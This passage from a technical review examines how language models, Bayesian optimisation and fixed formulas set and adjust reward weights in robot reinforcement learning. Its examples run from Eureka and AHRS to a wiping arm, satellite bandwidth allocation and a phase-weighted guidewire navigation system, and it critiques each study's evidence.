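The average is over all the robots in the simulation, so the last term equals 1 whenever they all move at the same speed, even if that speed is zero.

| Round | Speed weight a | k | Score |
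|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.27 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.13 |

The model's first reward was more than twice as good as the expert's. The model then cut the weight on speed, the task's main objective, and cut it again after the score collapsed. Its code comments give better scaling as the reason. Eureka-style prompts encourage such rescaling, but the term for the main objective may need to be larger than the others.

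Yang and colleagues found that Eureka's score fell during the search on 23% of the Isaac Gym tasks. In three quarters of those cases, the model, DeepSeek-V3, had changed only numbers. Sometimes it alternated between the same few values without making progress. These percentages come from only nine tasks, and stronger models may make fewer such mistakes.

Bayesian optimisation can also favour weights that scored well by chance. In one of URDP's rewards for the object-turning hand, it changed two numbers from 1.0 to 1.1134, and the score rose from 0.93 to 1.17. The code never uses one of those numbers, and the other adjusts a term worth at most 1 in a reward that also gives 100 for success. An 11% change seems unlikely to explain a 25% gain. A search that trains several policies and keeps the best tends to pick runs with a lucky seed, so the chosen weights need fresh runs before anyone relies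 on the score.

### R*: fitting the numbers to comparisons

Both approaches so far train policies to test each set of numbers. R\* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of this training by fitting the numbers to judgements about recorded behaviour. It keeps a collection of reward programs made of separate parts. A language model revises the programs, and a quarter of each new batch comes from moving a term from one program into another, which doesn't require calling the language model (*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, 2026).

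To set the numbers in the reward program, R* has the language model write several small programs that compare two short stretches of robot movement and pick the better one. It keeps a comparison when at least three of five programs agree. Three of five would always agree if every program had to choose one stretch, so this rule filters comparisons only if programs can return a tie. R* then adjusts the numbers to fit the comparisons it kept. It uses the same formula that RL-VLM-F uses to train a network, with each stretch's total reward in place of an image's score, but the result is still a readable program. An earlier system, *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment* (2024), also adjusted a reward's numbers until it ranked behaviour as a language model did.

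Comparisons replace the question of how large a weight should be with questions about which behaviour is better, which suit a language model. In the passage example, if energy is left out, preferring the careful route to the fast one implies that the contact weight is above 2. More comparisons between different routes would narrow the range further. Comparisons can only set a weight where the recorded behaviour involves a real trade-off, and voting will not remove a mistake that the comparison programs share.

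Li and colleagues found that R*'s rewards trained robots faster than Eureka's on eight simulated tasks, and to higher final success. They compared whole systems, so the results do not show how much of the improvement came from fitting the numbers and how much from recombining the reward terms.

### MoVLR: weights chosen after watching video

Training logs show how much reward each term earned, but they may not reveal that a robot is dragging one foot. *Embodied Learning of Reward for Musculoskeletal Control with Vision Language Models* (Soedarmadji, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds video to the search. Its system, MoVLR, controls a simulated human body with 700 muscles. Gemini 2.0 Flash processes video of the body's movement, assesses whether it improved on the best earlier attempt, and suggests changes to the terms and weights. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B then edits the reward code.

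The system uses a planner instead of training a policy, so each stage takes ten minutes or less. A full search has up to 15 stages. The record of weights shows a similar pattern in walking and in handling objects:

| Task | Largest weights early on | Terms that gained weight later |
|---|---|---|
| Walking on rough ground | Height, speed, balance | Foot placement, hips and knees, then step symmetry, torso and ankles |
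| Turning a bottle to a target position | Bottle position and orientation | Grasp quality, elbow position, finger coordination |

Soedarmadji and colleagues compare this to the way people learn movements, from rough stability to fine coordination. The prompt probably explains some of it, because it includes instructions to get the general task working before attending to details. The video shows the particular fault to correct, such as poor foot placement, and Gemini can suggest a new reward term for it as well as a new weight.

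With the same number of rounds, the body walked farther when trained with MoVLR than with a version of Eureka given written summaries of each attempt, or with a method given four still images. This is good evidence that video helps. The walking was still much slower than the target of about 1 metre per second. In ten seconds, the body covered 2.76 metres on rough ground and 2.25 metres on a slope.

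Rewards found on flat ground also transferred to other conditions to some extent. Without further changes, they gave 2.41 metres on rough ground and 1.99 metres on the slope. For a body with weakened leg muscles, they gave 5.12 metres, slightly better than the 4.8 metres from rewards tuned for that body.

### Choosing a method

A language model is a better choice than an optimiser when few training runs are possible and something is plainly wrong. It can use a log or video to identify the likely cause and make a large correction, whereas an optimiser starts with no information about what the weights mean. A language model can also work from a list of requirements when there is no single success score.

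An optimiser is better at the smaller adjustments that follow, if it has a reliable score and enough tests. Its advantage is clearest when weights can be tested without training. *PRISM* (2026) uses Bayesian optimisation to set the cost weights of a planner for two robot arms, and each test is a single simulated episode.

The evidence favours using both a language model and Bayesian optimisation. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that Bayesian optimisation chose better weights than a language model did. *Beyond Pixels* (2026), which learns rewards from a few demonstrations, starts the optimiser from the language model's weights because they usually have a plausible order of magnitude. The optimiser then doesn't begin by testing weights that are hundreds of times too large.

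*Chain of Uncertain Rewards* tunes each term separately to run fewer tests. This is risky when terms interact. In the passage example, when the energy weight is 0.05, the robot barely moves whether the contact weight is 10 or 1, so testing the contact weight separately would give no reason to prefer 10. But when the energy weight is 0.01, the robot makes 2 contacts if the contact weight is 10 and 12 contacts if it is 1.

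An optimiser also improves only what its score measures. If the score for the passage robot counts runs that reach the end, the careful and fast routes both get the maximum score, and the optimiser may return weights that produce 12 contacts. Subtracting contacts from the score would mean deciding how much progress each contact is worth, which is the original problem of choosing a weight. Setting a limit, such as no more than two contacts per run, is easier, and either method can then search for weights that meet it.

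## Changing the weights while the policy is training

A designer can change the weights partway through a training run and let the same policy keep learning, instead of starting a new run for each set of weights.

One reason to change the weights during training is that some terms are easier to learn after others. If contacts carry a heavy penalty from the start, the passage robot may learn to stay still, because it hits the wall long before it learns to travel. With a light penalty it can learn to travel first, and a heavier penalty can then teach it to avoid contacts. Khandelwal and Gupta's four-legged robot similarly collapsed under heavy penalties early in training but benefited from them later. Changing the weights can also correct a policy that neglects one term. If the training log shows that the robot travels well but ignores contacts, a large model can raise the contact weight without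 discarding what the robot has learned.

Changing the weights during training can work without a language model. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) first trains a robot on the reward terms for completing the task, then adds the terms for how it should behave. In almost all cases, this did better than training on the full reward from the start, especially when the behaviour terms had large weights. But *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (2024), which describes a similar two-stage method, reports that a successful policy sometimes got worse after the switch to the second stage.

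### Why the critic falls behind

Suppose the passage robot has learned the fast route with a contact weight of 1. The critic predicts a return of 100 − 12 = 88 from the start of the passage. The designer then raises the weight to 3. The same behaviour now has a return of 100 − 3 × 12 = 64, but the critic still predicts 88.

The policy learns from the advantage, which is the return minus the critic's prediction. The table shows each route's advantage just after the change.

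| Route | Return at w = 3 | Advantage with the old prediction (88) | Advantage with the correct prediction (64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 64 | −24 | 0 |
| Careful | 74 | −14 | +10 |

Both routes earn less than the old prediction, so the algorithm discourages the careful route even though it is now the better one. Many PPO implementations subtract the average advantage in each batch, which removes an error that is the same everywhere. But this error shrinks along the fast route, from 24 at the start, where 12 contacts lie ahead, to 12 when six remain and zero when none do. The algorithm therefore discourages actions near the start more than actions near the end, even when they are equally good.

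A single critic has to relearn its predictions from new experience. If the weights change again before it has done so, it is always chasing a moving target. Separate critics for each term avoid this delay. One predicts 100 units of progress and the other predicts 12 contacts, so the program can compute the new value at once:

V(s) = w₁V₁(s) + w₂V₂(s) = 1 × 100 − 3 × 12 = 64

This works because the weights don't affect how much progress or how many contacts a given policy produces. But they affect which policy the robot learns next, so as the robot moves to the careful route, the critics still have to learn that it makes 80 units of progress and 2 contacts.

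Designers can also give each group of reward terms its own critic. *SSR* (2026), which trains humanoid robots to walk, has separate groups for locomotion, foot placement and style, with fixed weights of 1.0, 0.25 and 0.2. Changing a whole group's weight then doesn't require its critic to relearn, but changing a weight inside the group does.

### Stored rewards go out of date

SAC has a further problem because it reuses stored experience. If the program has stored only the total reward for each step, an old wall contact still has a penalty of 1 while a new one has a penalty of 3, and the critic trains on both. The program can avoid this by storing the value of each term and recomputing the reward with the current weights. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* does this when it switches to the full reward.

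Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues (2026) tested training without this fix in *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained teams of simulated agents, not robots, with QMIX, an algorithm that reuses up to 5,000 stored episodes. A small language model, Qwen 2.5 3B, set five weights from an operator's instruction. The weights defined a potential, so the added reward would not have changed the goal if the weights had stayed fixed.

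They compared three ways of applying the model's weights. One used new weights in every episode, another kept them fixed for long stretches of training, and another moved only a fifth of the way towards the model's latest weights each time:

new weights = 0.2 × model's weights + 0.8 × old weights

The table shows average success over five seeds.

| Weights | Reaching landmarks | Collecting food | Simulated combat |
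|---|---|---|---|
| No added reward | 74.4% | 0.1% | 98.8% |
| New in every episode | 15.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% |
| Fixed for long stretches | 84.1% | 94.4% | 99.8% |
| Smoothed | 86.7% | 95.9% | 99.9% |

Frequent changes caused performance to collapse on the landmark task but did little harm on the others. On the food task, agents almost never succeeded without the added reward, so even an inconsistent one was useful. The size of the collapse on the landmark task is surprising, since the added reward was only about 5% as large as the task's own reward. The collapse also depended on the algorithm. With VDN, a simpler relative of QMIX, frequent changes lowered success only from 80.0% to 75.2%. Keddouri and colleagues attribute the collapse to a combination of outdated stored rewards and moving targets, but they did not measure how much each contributed.

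In three further runs, a trained team with 80% success received new weights once, for a different instruction each time, and trained for another 5,000 episodes. Success fell to 0.5% or less in every run, even though the weights stayed fixed after that one change. No control run kept the old weights, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the new weights and how much from restarting training.

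### AHRS: choosing a rule instead of numbers

Huang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning*, combined separate critics with a language model. Their system, AHRS, uses PPO and a critic network with one branch for each reward term. Each branch predicts the return from its own term and yields its own advantage, Aₖ. The policy then learns from the weighted sum

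w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₙAₙ

These weights come on top of any already in the original reward code.

Before training, GPT-4o writes rules for computing the weights. It is prompted to write at least six and is given an example from HD-PPO, an earlier method that uses a human-written rule. The rules use the mean and variance of each reward term's return. Some favour terms with high or steady returns, one favours terms whose returns are both high and unsteady, and another favours terms whose returns are improving quickly.

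Every 100 epochs, GPT-4o receives the latest means and variances, the figures from up to five earlier checks, the task description and the environment code. It replies with the number of one rule. The program applies that rule and adds 0.5 to each result, which normally keeps every term contributing to the reward. A run takes between 1,000 and 3,000 epochs, so GPT-4o chooses a rule 10 to 30 times.

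Suppose the return for speed has risen from 24 to 30 since the last check, and the return for balance from 5 to 10. A rule based on each term's share of the total gives 30/40 = 0.75 for speed and 0.25 for balance. Adding 0.5 to each gives weights of 1.25 and 0.75. A rule based on the rate of improvement gives 6/24 = 0.25 for speed and 5/5 = 1 for balance, and the same addition gives weights of 0.75 and 1.5. GPT-4o chooses the rule, which determines whether speed or balance gets the larger weight, but it doesn't choose any of the numbers.

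Rules can fail too. If the second term is a penalty with a return of −10, the share rule, taken literally, gives 30/20 = 1.5 for the first term and −10/20 = −0.5 for the penalty. The program then adds 0.5, which makes the penalty's weight zero, so the penalty has no effect on training.

AHRS also has an auxiliary reward term that GPT-4o writes before training. The table shows the average total reward on six simulated tasks. In the last two columns, AHRS picks a rule at random or has GPT-4o write the weights directly.

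| Task | PPO | HD-PPO | AHRS without auxiliary term | AHRS | Random rule | Direct weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot on rough ground | 22.26 | 23.25 | 23.47 | 23.64 | 22.61 | 23.01 |
| Ant (simple four-legged robot) | 9,503 | 8,852 | 9,562 | 10,118 | 9,302 | 9,281 |
| Shadow robot hand | 7,000 | 7,350 | 7,448 | 7,642 | 6,817 | 7,100 |
| Quadcopter | 1,268 | 1,291 | 1,297 | 1,344 | 1,300 | 1,220 |
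| Allegro robot hand | 4,502 | 4,409 | 4,582 | 4,647 | 4,018 | 3,847 |
| Cassie (two-legged robot) | 1.55 | 1.61 | 1.69 | 1.67 | 1.58 | 1.62 |

AHRS scored 6.5% higher than PPO on average. Without the auxiliary term, the gain works out at about 4.3%, and on some tasks it was well within the variation between runs. On the ant task, for example, the difference was 59 points and the standard deviations were over 300.

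On all six tasks, letting GPT-4o write the weights directly did worse than letting it choose a rule. It also did worse than plain PPO on the ant and quadcopter, and by 15% on the Allegro hand. Huang and colleagues attribute this to unstable weights. The choice of rule also mattered, since picking rules at random did worse than PPO on three tasks.

The results provide less evidence about the effect of separate critics. HD-PPO also has them, and its average gain over PPO was only about 1%. The study did not test a version of AHRS with separate branches and constant weights, so it is unclear how much of AHRS's gain came from changing the weights during training.

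### The wiping robot: fixing the reward before the weights

The wiping study by Liu and colleagues shows why a designer should check the form of the reward before asking a model to adjust its weights. A simulated robot arm has to wipe through two points on a surface while pressing with 60 newtons. The original reward function gave reward for good contact at every step, so the robot could collect more by continuing to wipe than by finishing. Four of five training runs settled on poor behaviour, and in about half the cases the robot kept wiping without finishing.

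The new reward uses rings around the next point and gives credit for contact and force only once in each ring. If there are ten rings and good wiping earns 1 in each, the robot can earn at most 10 for quality, however long it wipes. After that, further movement brings only penalties, so any positive reward for finishing makes it worthwhile to stop. A finishing reward that is too large can still make the robot rush.

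Language models adjust the reward's weights during training, while its form stays fixed. The weights don't change for the first 300,000 steps. Every 100,000 steps after that, the system tests the policy in 50 episodes. It keeps the current weights if the average force is within 5 newtons of the target, the force has become steadier, and the completion rate has not dropped much. Otherwise, GPT-4 reads the results and can ask for more detail. If the robot is failing to reach the points, a vision version of GPT-4 describes what went wrong from the final image. If the force is wrong, GPT-4 can ask for its distribution.

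GPT-4 then writes a one-sentence diagnosis and new values for 11 settings. Most of the settings are weights, but others include force limits and the width of the range of forces that earn a reward. In one case, the vision model reported that the arm had failed before touching the table, and GPT-4 raised the reward for wiping the first point. Liu and colleagues partly set the order of learning themselves by instructing GPT-4 in the prompt to start with navigation and move on to force once the robot has mastered navigation.

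The table separates the effects of the two changes, averaged over five seeds.

| Method | Success | Steps to finish | Total force error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 58% | 38 | 267 |
| Bounded reward, constant weights | 92% | 29 | 333 |
| Bounded reward, weights adjusted by GPT-4 | 98% | 25 | 243 |

The success rate rose by 40 percentage points, 34 of them from bounding the reward. The weight changes added the other six and cut the force error by 27%. The error adds up over time, so part of that cut comes from finishing sooner. The error per step fell by roughly 15%. The force figures for the original reward leave out episodes in which the robot wiped until time ran out, so they are hard to compare with the others.

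GPT-4 helped more when the starting weights were bad. In another test, the reward for completing navigation started at a tenth of the reward for wiping quality. The success rate reached 40% by 500,000 steps when GPT-4 adjusted the weights, but was still near zero after 600,000 steps when they stayed constant.

This is good evidence that a language model can rescue a training run with badly chosen weights. But a short script could also have emphasised navigation first and force later, and the study did not test one. It also did not train a new policy with GPT-4's final weights from the start, which would have shown whether the robot needed weights that changed during training or just better ones. All the tests were in simulation.

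### A case against changing weights

Li (2026), in *When Adaptive Rewards Hurt*, found that keeping the weights nearly constant can work far better than adapting them. The policy divides bandwidth among the 19 beams of a simulated communications satellite rather than controlling a robot, but it is trained with PPO and a weighted reward in the same way. The reward has terms for data rate, outages, switching, overflowing queues and fairness, and another program changes their weights when the traffic pattern changes.

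A small neural network produced almost constant weights for three traffic patterns that it had not trained on, and the policy reached 342.1 megabits per second (Mbps). When the network instead followed weights tuned for each pattern, the policy averaged only 103.3 Mbps over eight seeds, with a standard deviation of 96.8. The weights changed about every 200 steps. When changes were gradual and limited to one per 1,000 steps, the policy reached 34.7 Mbps, compared with 82.6 Mbps for unrestricted changes.

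Li concludes that PPO needs a nearly constant reward because the critic has to start learning again after each change. The moving-target problem makes this plausible, but the two versions compared also used very different weights. The weight on switching stayed between 0.004 and 0.042 in the near-constant version, but was 0.96 for one traffic pattern in the changing version. No reported run held the tuned weights fixed, so their values may have been part of the problem. Even the slower version changed the weights every 1,000 steps, and PPO programs often collect about 2,000 steps for one update, so the weights could differ within a single batch.

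Changing the weights infrequently did no visible harm. The next table shows results over three seeds. Where the study reports the number of weight changes, there were four to ten in 500,000 steps.

| How the weights were set | Known traffic (Mbps) | New traffic (Mbps) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 330.7 | not reported |
| Rules written by an expert | 342.8 | 305.8 |
| Small neural network | 357.9 | 325.2 |
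| Fine-tuned language model | 192.4 | 45.3 |

On known traffic, the expert's rules and the neural network did slightly better than constant weights, though the differences were smaller than the variation between seeds. The language model, Qwen3-4B, did much worse. It alternated between weights of about 0.005 and 0.50 on outages, and each call took about 14 seconds. The weights changed at most ten times in a run, so the policy had around 50,000 steps to adjust to each set. The poor results may therefore be due as much to bad weights as to the changes, since training with almost no penalty for outages does little to teach the policy to prevent them.

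The tuned weights came from one-weight tests. Li raised or lowered a single weight by 20%, trained for 50,000 steps, and measured the change in data rate. Raising the switching penalty added 157 Mbps for one new traffic pattern and 130 Mbps for another. For a third, the largest gain was 35 Mbps, from raising the weight on data rate. These tests are a tenth as long as a full training run, so they are a quick way to find out which weights matter. However, the reported gains are the largest from three rounds of tests on five weights. Given how much results varied between seeds, some of the gains may be luck.

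The study reports no spread for the near-constant result of 342.1 Mbps, and its simulator simplifies the satellite's orbit and the interference between beams. It also did not test the most direct remedies for an outdated critic. Li suggests a separate critic for each traffic pattern as future work. Separate critics for each reward term, or a policy and critic that take the weights as input, would also be worth testing.

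### Adjusting weights with a formula

A language model is not necessary when the designer can state a limit for each penalty. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, introduced ROGER, a formula that shifts weight from the main reward to the penalties as a robot gets closer to its limits. For each penalty, the program makes a cautious estimate pᵢ from recent episodes, allowing for three standard deviations of variation, and compares it with the limit τᵢ:

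Δ = min(1, Σ (pᵢ/τᵢ)²)

weight on the main reward = 1 − Δ

The penalties share the remaining weight, Δ, in proportion to (pᵢ/τᵢ)².

Suppose a walking robot's sideways and forward tilt are each limited to 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. If the estimates are 0.1 for sideways tilt and 0.06 for forward tilt, their penalties get weights of 0.25 and 0.09, and speed gets 0.66. If the sideways estimate rises to 0.2, the weight on speed drops to zero and the robot learns only to reduce its tilt.

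In simulation, a 60-kilogram four-legged robot trained with ROGER exceeded the tilt limits once in 50,000 steps. Its final speed was at least 50% higher than with carefully tuned constant penalties or with CRPO, which trains only on a penalty whenever the robot exceeds its limit. It was as fast as a robot trained on speed alone, which tilted by more than 30 degrees. A physical robot learned to walk from scratch in five trials of about an hour each, without falling.

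ROGER recalculates the weights for every step of the walking cycle, far more often than the satellite system did. Learning still worked, probably for several reasons. The weights change smoothly with the robot's own behaviour, and the program keeps the rewards and penalties separate until it computes the advantages. The four-legged robot's learning rule also has no critic network that could become outdated. It compares each return with the average of recent returns, which already reflect the new weights.

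ROGER also worked with PPO, which has a critic. A simulated one-legged hopper trained this way travelled 20% farther and used 57% less torque than with the standard reward. It could still fall, because its balance is too sensitive for the formula's assumptions to hold.

The limits are easier to choose than weights because they have physical units. An engineer may know how far a robot can safely tilt without knowing how to weight tilt against speed. The calculation also takes less than half a millisecond. But the formula can only balance terms already in the reward. It could not have detected from an image that the wiping arm never touched the table. Nobody has yet compared ROGER directly with AHRS or GPT-4's adjustments on the same robot.

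### How often, how far and with what critic

The weight changes that worked were far apart. They were 100 epochs apart in AHRS, which used PPO and a language model, and at least 100,000 steps apart for the wiping robot. Changing the weights every episode or every few hundred steps caused trouble when a learned critic had to adjust to each change. A fixed interval is only a rough guide, because critics learn at different speeds. It is safer to watch the critic's prediction error, which should jump after a change, and wait until it settles before changing the weights again.

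Weights that are working also don't need to be changed. In *SUN*, GPT-5.5 adjusts the weights and trains the policy again when the success rate falls below a set fraction of its best value, but it cannot change the definition of the task. The policy makes limited corrections to another policy that has already learned from demonstrations, which restricts how much damage bad weights can do.

Changing a weight in small steps keeps the critic's error small. If the passage robot's contact weight goes from 1 to 1.4 instead of straight to 3, the value of the fast route falls from 88 to 83.2, not to 64. Even with small steps, behaviour can change abruptly, because the best route switches when the weight passes 2. The designer should therefore check progress and contacts separately after each change, since totals computed with different weights are not comparable.

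A language model's choices also need limits. In AHRS, having the language model choose among tested rules worked better than having it write numbers, and Liu and colleagues suggest an optional cap that limits any goal's weight to twice that of the others. A program should check the signs of the weights, too. In Li's early experiments, the language model gave negative weights to penalties that the code already subtracted, which turned them into rewards. The mistake went unnoticed through four rounds of experiments.

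With PPO, separate critics for the reward terms are the most direct protection against outdated value estimates if the weights will change several times. With SAC, the program should also store each term's value so that it can recompute old rewards with the new weights. If a designer has only one critic and expects only one or two changes, it is simpler to pause the policy's updates after each change and train the critic on fresh experience until its predictions fit the new weights.

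The weights should stay constant for the last part of training, so that the policy finishes learning under the priorities the designer wants. It is then worth training a second policy with those final weights from the start. If it does as well as the first, the designer can keep the weights and drop the schedule.

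## Changing the weights with the phase of a surgical task

The wiping robot's weights changed between parts of training, but some tasks need different priorities within a single attempt. To reach a blocked artery, for example, a doctor pushes a thin, flexible guidewire through the patient's blood vessels and twists the outer end to steer the tip. The wire can advance quickly along a straight vessel, but at a branch the tip has to point the right way before it moves on. If the wire presses against the vessel wall, the doctor may have to pull it back.

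Tian and colleagues' guidewire system weights four reward terms according to the phase of the procedure, which a vision-language model identifies during training.

### Four phases and four reward terms

The phases are cruising along a vessel, steering at a branch, pulling back, and final alignment near the target. The model is Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the same small open model that APPLV uses. It receives an image of the vessel, the position of the wire's tip, the goal, and a description of the nearby geometry, including any branches. An added output layer gives a probability for each phase.

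Rules written by experts supplied the labels for fine-tuning, and an operator checked them. Tian and colleagues then kept the model unchanged while SAC trained the policy in simulation. The reward terms at each step are:

- progress: the distance gained along the centreline of the vessel
- contact: minus the number of steps so far in which the wire has touched the wall
- deviation: minus the tip's distance from the centreline
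- bending: minus the square of the wire's curvature

A risk indicator, ξ (xi), combines contact, deviation and bending:

ξ = 1 − exp(−(a × contact steps + b × deviation + c × curvature²))

Here a, b and c are constants. The indicator is 0 when the wire is straight and centred and has not touched the wall, and it approaches 1 as any of the three quantities grows. The table shows how the indicator affects the weights, with each entry multiplying a base weight.

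| Phase | Progress | Contact | Deviation | Bending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 1 − ξ | 1 + ξ | 1 | 1 |
| Branch | 1 − ξ | 1 + ξ | 1 + ξ | 1 + ξ |
| Retraction | 0 | 1 + ξ | 1 + ξ | 1 + ξ |
| Final alignment | 1 − ξ | 1 + ξ | 1 + ξ | 1 + ξ |

During retraction, progress has no weight, so the robot loses no reward by moving away from the target. The formulas for a branch and for final alignment are identical, so any difference in priorities between those two phases must come from the base weights. People tuned these weights separately for each phase, and the paper does not list them.

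When the model is unsure of the phase, the system blends the rewards:

r = Σ p(g) × (weighted sum of the four terms in phase g)

where p(g) is the probability that the model gives to phase g.

### One step in different phases

Suppose every base weight is 1 and the risk indicator is 0.5. In one step, the progress term is 2, the contact term −1, the deviation term −0.5 and the bending term −0.2. With the cruise weights, the reward is

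0.5 × 2 − 1.5 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = −1.2

With the retraction weights, it is

0 × 2 − 1.5 × 1 − 1.5 × 0.5 − 1.5 × 0.2 = −2.55

If the model gives cruise a probability of 80% and retraction 20%, the reward is 0.8 × (−1.2) + 0.2 × (−2.55) = −1.47.

These numbers matter only in comparison with the rewards for other actions. If the robot instead pulled back by 2 units, the deviation and bending penalties would fall to 0.1 each, but the contact term would stay at −1 because it counts past contacts.

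| Phase according to the model | Reward for advancing | Reward for pulling back |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise | **−1.2** | −2.7 |
| 80% cruise, 20% retraction | **−1.47** | −2.52 |
| Retraction | −2.55 | **−1.8** |

If the risk stays the same, pulling back earns the higher immediate reward only when the model assigns retraction a probability above two thirds. So although blending changes the reward gradually, the best action for that step still switches at a threshold.

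### Results on a physical vessel model

After training, Tian and colleagues ran the policy on a physical robot with two arms that take turns gripping and advancing the wire. The wire moved through a model of human blood vessels in which a pump circulated a blood-like fluid. For each type of vessel, the table shows the number of successes in 30 trials and the average number of steps.

| Method | Coronary (heart) | Carotid (neck) | Renal (kidney) |
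|---|---|---|---|
| Phase-dependent weights | 30, in 41.6 steps | 29, in 49.3 steps | 30, in 30.8 steps |
| Without the vision-language model | 22, in 78.5 steps | 23, in 49.7 steps | 22, in 38.4 steps |
| Standard SAC | 21, in 80.6 steps | 22, in 46.4 steps | 22, in 33.2 steps |
| PPO | 20, in 99.4 steps | 21, in 59.7 steps | 20, in 41.8 steps |
| Expert by hand | 28 | 29 | 30 |

Across the three vessels, the full system succeeded in 89 of 90 trials, compared with 67 without the vision-language model, 65 for standard SAC and 87 for the expert. Two other learning algorithms, TD3 and DDPG, did worse than SAC.

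The reduction in steps was less consistent. The full system needed about half as many steps as standard SAC in the coronary vessels and 7% fewer in the renal vessels. In the carotid vessels, it needed almost as many steps as the version without the model, and standard SAC needed slightly fewer.

The difference in success is large, but the study reports no repeated training runs, so some of it could be due to the random seed. The simulator also had exactly the same vessel shapes as the physical model, so the trials tested whether the policy could transfer from simulation to hardware, but not whether it could handle a new patient's anatomy.

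Anatomy that a controller has not seen in training can be much harder for it. Robertshaw, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe Autonomous Robotic Endovascular Interventions using World Models*, trained guidewire controllers on ten patients' vessels and tested them in simulation on five other patients' vessels. SAC succeeded in 36% of attempts. TD-MPC2, which learns to predict the effects of its actions and uses those predictions to plan, succeeded in 58%.

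That study also measured how hard the tip pressed on the vessel wall. The average force with TD-MPC2 was 0.15 newtons, a tenth of a proposed threshold for rupturing a vessel. Tian and colleagues report neither forces nor contacts from their trials, so it is unclear whether the phase-dependent weights made their robot gentler.

### Was the large model needed?

In the guidewire study, the model only named the phase. People chose the four phases, wrote the formulas and tuned the base weights. Tian and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model's reasoning about the procedure, but their results are evidence about recognising phases, not about a large model's ability to choose weights. In *SUN*, by contrast, a language model sets the weights for each stage.

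Removing the vision-language model also removed the system's way of telling the phases apart, and the study does not report which weights replaced the phase-dependent ones. The 22 additional successes may come from using different weights in different phases, regardless of how the phase is identified. The researchers could have tested this by keeping the phase-dependent weights and using a short program to identify the phase.

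*Simulation of Surgical Suturing Using Position-Based Dynamics and the Material Point Method* (2026) divides a stitch into inserting the needle, driving it through the tissue and pulling it out. Each phase has its own reward, with weights set by people, and the simulator applies the reward for the current phase. *RMTL* (2026), which trains robot arms, selects the current subtask with either a fixed rule based on distance or a learned manager. In a separate step, a vision-language model scores the robot's progress on that subtask.

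A rule can also switch between policies on a physical guidewire robot. In *Toward AI Autonomous Navigation for Mechanical Thrombectomy Using Hierarchical Modular Multi-Agent Reinforcement*, Robertshaw, Fischer and colleagues (2026) trained a separate policy for each section of the route from the groin to the neck. A program chooses between them based on the positions of the wire and its target. On a physical vessel model, the robot reached the right common carotid artery in every trial and the right internal carotid artery, which is farther along, in 80%. It failed on the left side, where the researchers had deliberately used a straight catheter that even an expert could not steer into the artery.

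Tian and colleagues compared their model with a rule-based classifier, but only on naming the phase. The model was right in 647 of 700 cases (92%), with similar accuracy in all four phases. The classifier was right in 180 (26%), about the same as random guessing. Always answering "cruise" would have been right in 300 (43%).

This result is strange because expert rules generated the labels. A classifier that used those rules and the same information should have matched most of the labels. The paper does not describe the rules it tested, so their poor score is weak evidence of how well a carefully written program would do. The vision-language model's input already includes nearby branches and the position of the tip, which are enough for a rule such as "use the branch weights within 5 millimetres of a branch".

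The guidewire model's accuracy is good, but it was measured in a narrow setting, and surgical video is harder. In *SurgAtlas*, Bellos, Hardin and colleagues (2026) compared models on Cholec80, a collection of gallbladder surgery videos. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is larger than the related guidewire model but has no surgical training, named the phase correctly 30.5% of the time, while the best model trained on surgical data reached 76.4%. A hospital version of the guidewire system would probably need fine-tuning on images from real procedures, which people would have to label.

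### How good can constant weights be?

A robot with constant weights can still learn to pull the wire back from a wrong branch. Training maximises the return over the whole episode, so the reward for reaching the target later can outweigh the progress lost by retreating. Changing the weights by phase may make this easier to learn. It can also express a real change in priorities, for instance if touching the wall is more dangerous at a branch than elsewhere.

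Two other studies suggest that a baseline with constant weights can do better than the 72% that standard SAC achieved in the guidewire trials. *Learning Expert Strategy for Autonomous Robotic Endovascular Intervention via Decoupled Procedural Execution* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) comes from the same laboratory and used the same model of robot. Its version of SAC, which had a memory of recent observations, succeeded in 90% to 94% of simulated attempts with constant weights.

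They then added a program that adjusts each of the policy's movements to stay within limits on bending and distance from the wall. The success rate rose to between 96% and 98%. On a physical vessel model, the combined system succeeded in 18 of 20 trials without breaking its distance limits. The vessels differed from those in the phase study, and plain SAC ran only in simulation, so the results are not directly comparable. Even so, part of the phase system's lead may come from a weak baseline.

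Robertshaw, Boels and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Experience Fusion for Multi-Task World Model Control in Endovascular Navigation*, used one simple reward for all five sections of a route from the groin to the neck:

r = −0.00015 − 0.001 × (change in remaining distance) + (1 if the target is reached, otherwise 0)

A controller based on TD-MPC2 trained with this reward on 30 patients' vessels, then succeeded in 90% of simulated attempts in the vessels of ten new patients. Each attempt covered only one section of the route. The result shows that a robot can learn to steer through different kinds of vessel with fixed reward weights. However, the reward ignores contact with the vessel wall, so a designer who cares about gentleness would need to add more terms.

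### Problems in the formulas

Tian and colleagues designed the retraction phase to shorten contact with the wall, but the number of contact steps never falls within an episode, so pulling the wire away stops the per-step penalty from growing but doesn't remove it. Suppose an episode lasts 50 steps, the contact weight is 1 and there is no discounting. A single touch at step 10 then lowers the episode's total reward by 41, while the same touch at step 45 lowers it by 6.

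The count also keeps the risk indicator ξ high. If its constant a is 0.1, 20 steps of contact keep ξ above 0.86 for the rest of the episode. The multiplier on progress therefore stays below 0.14 in every phase, even after the wire has returned to the middle of the vessel. As the paper describes it, the policy's input includes neither the count nor the phase, so the policy may lack the information that explains why progress earns less reward. A penalty for current contact would avoid the problem with the count.

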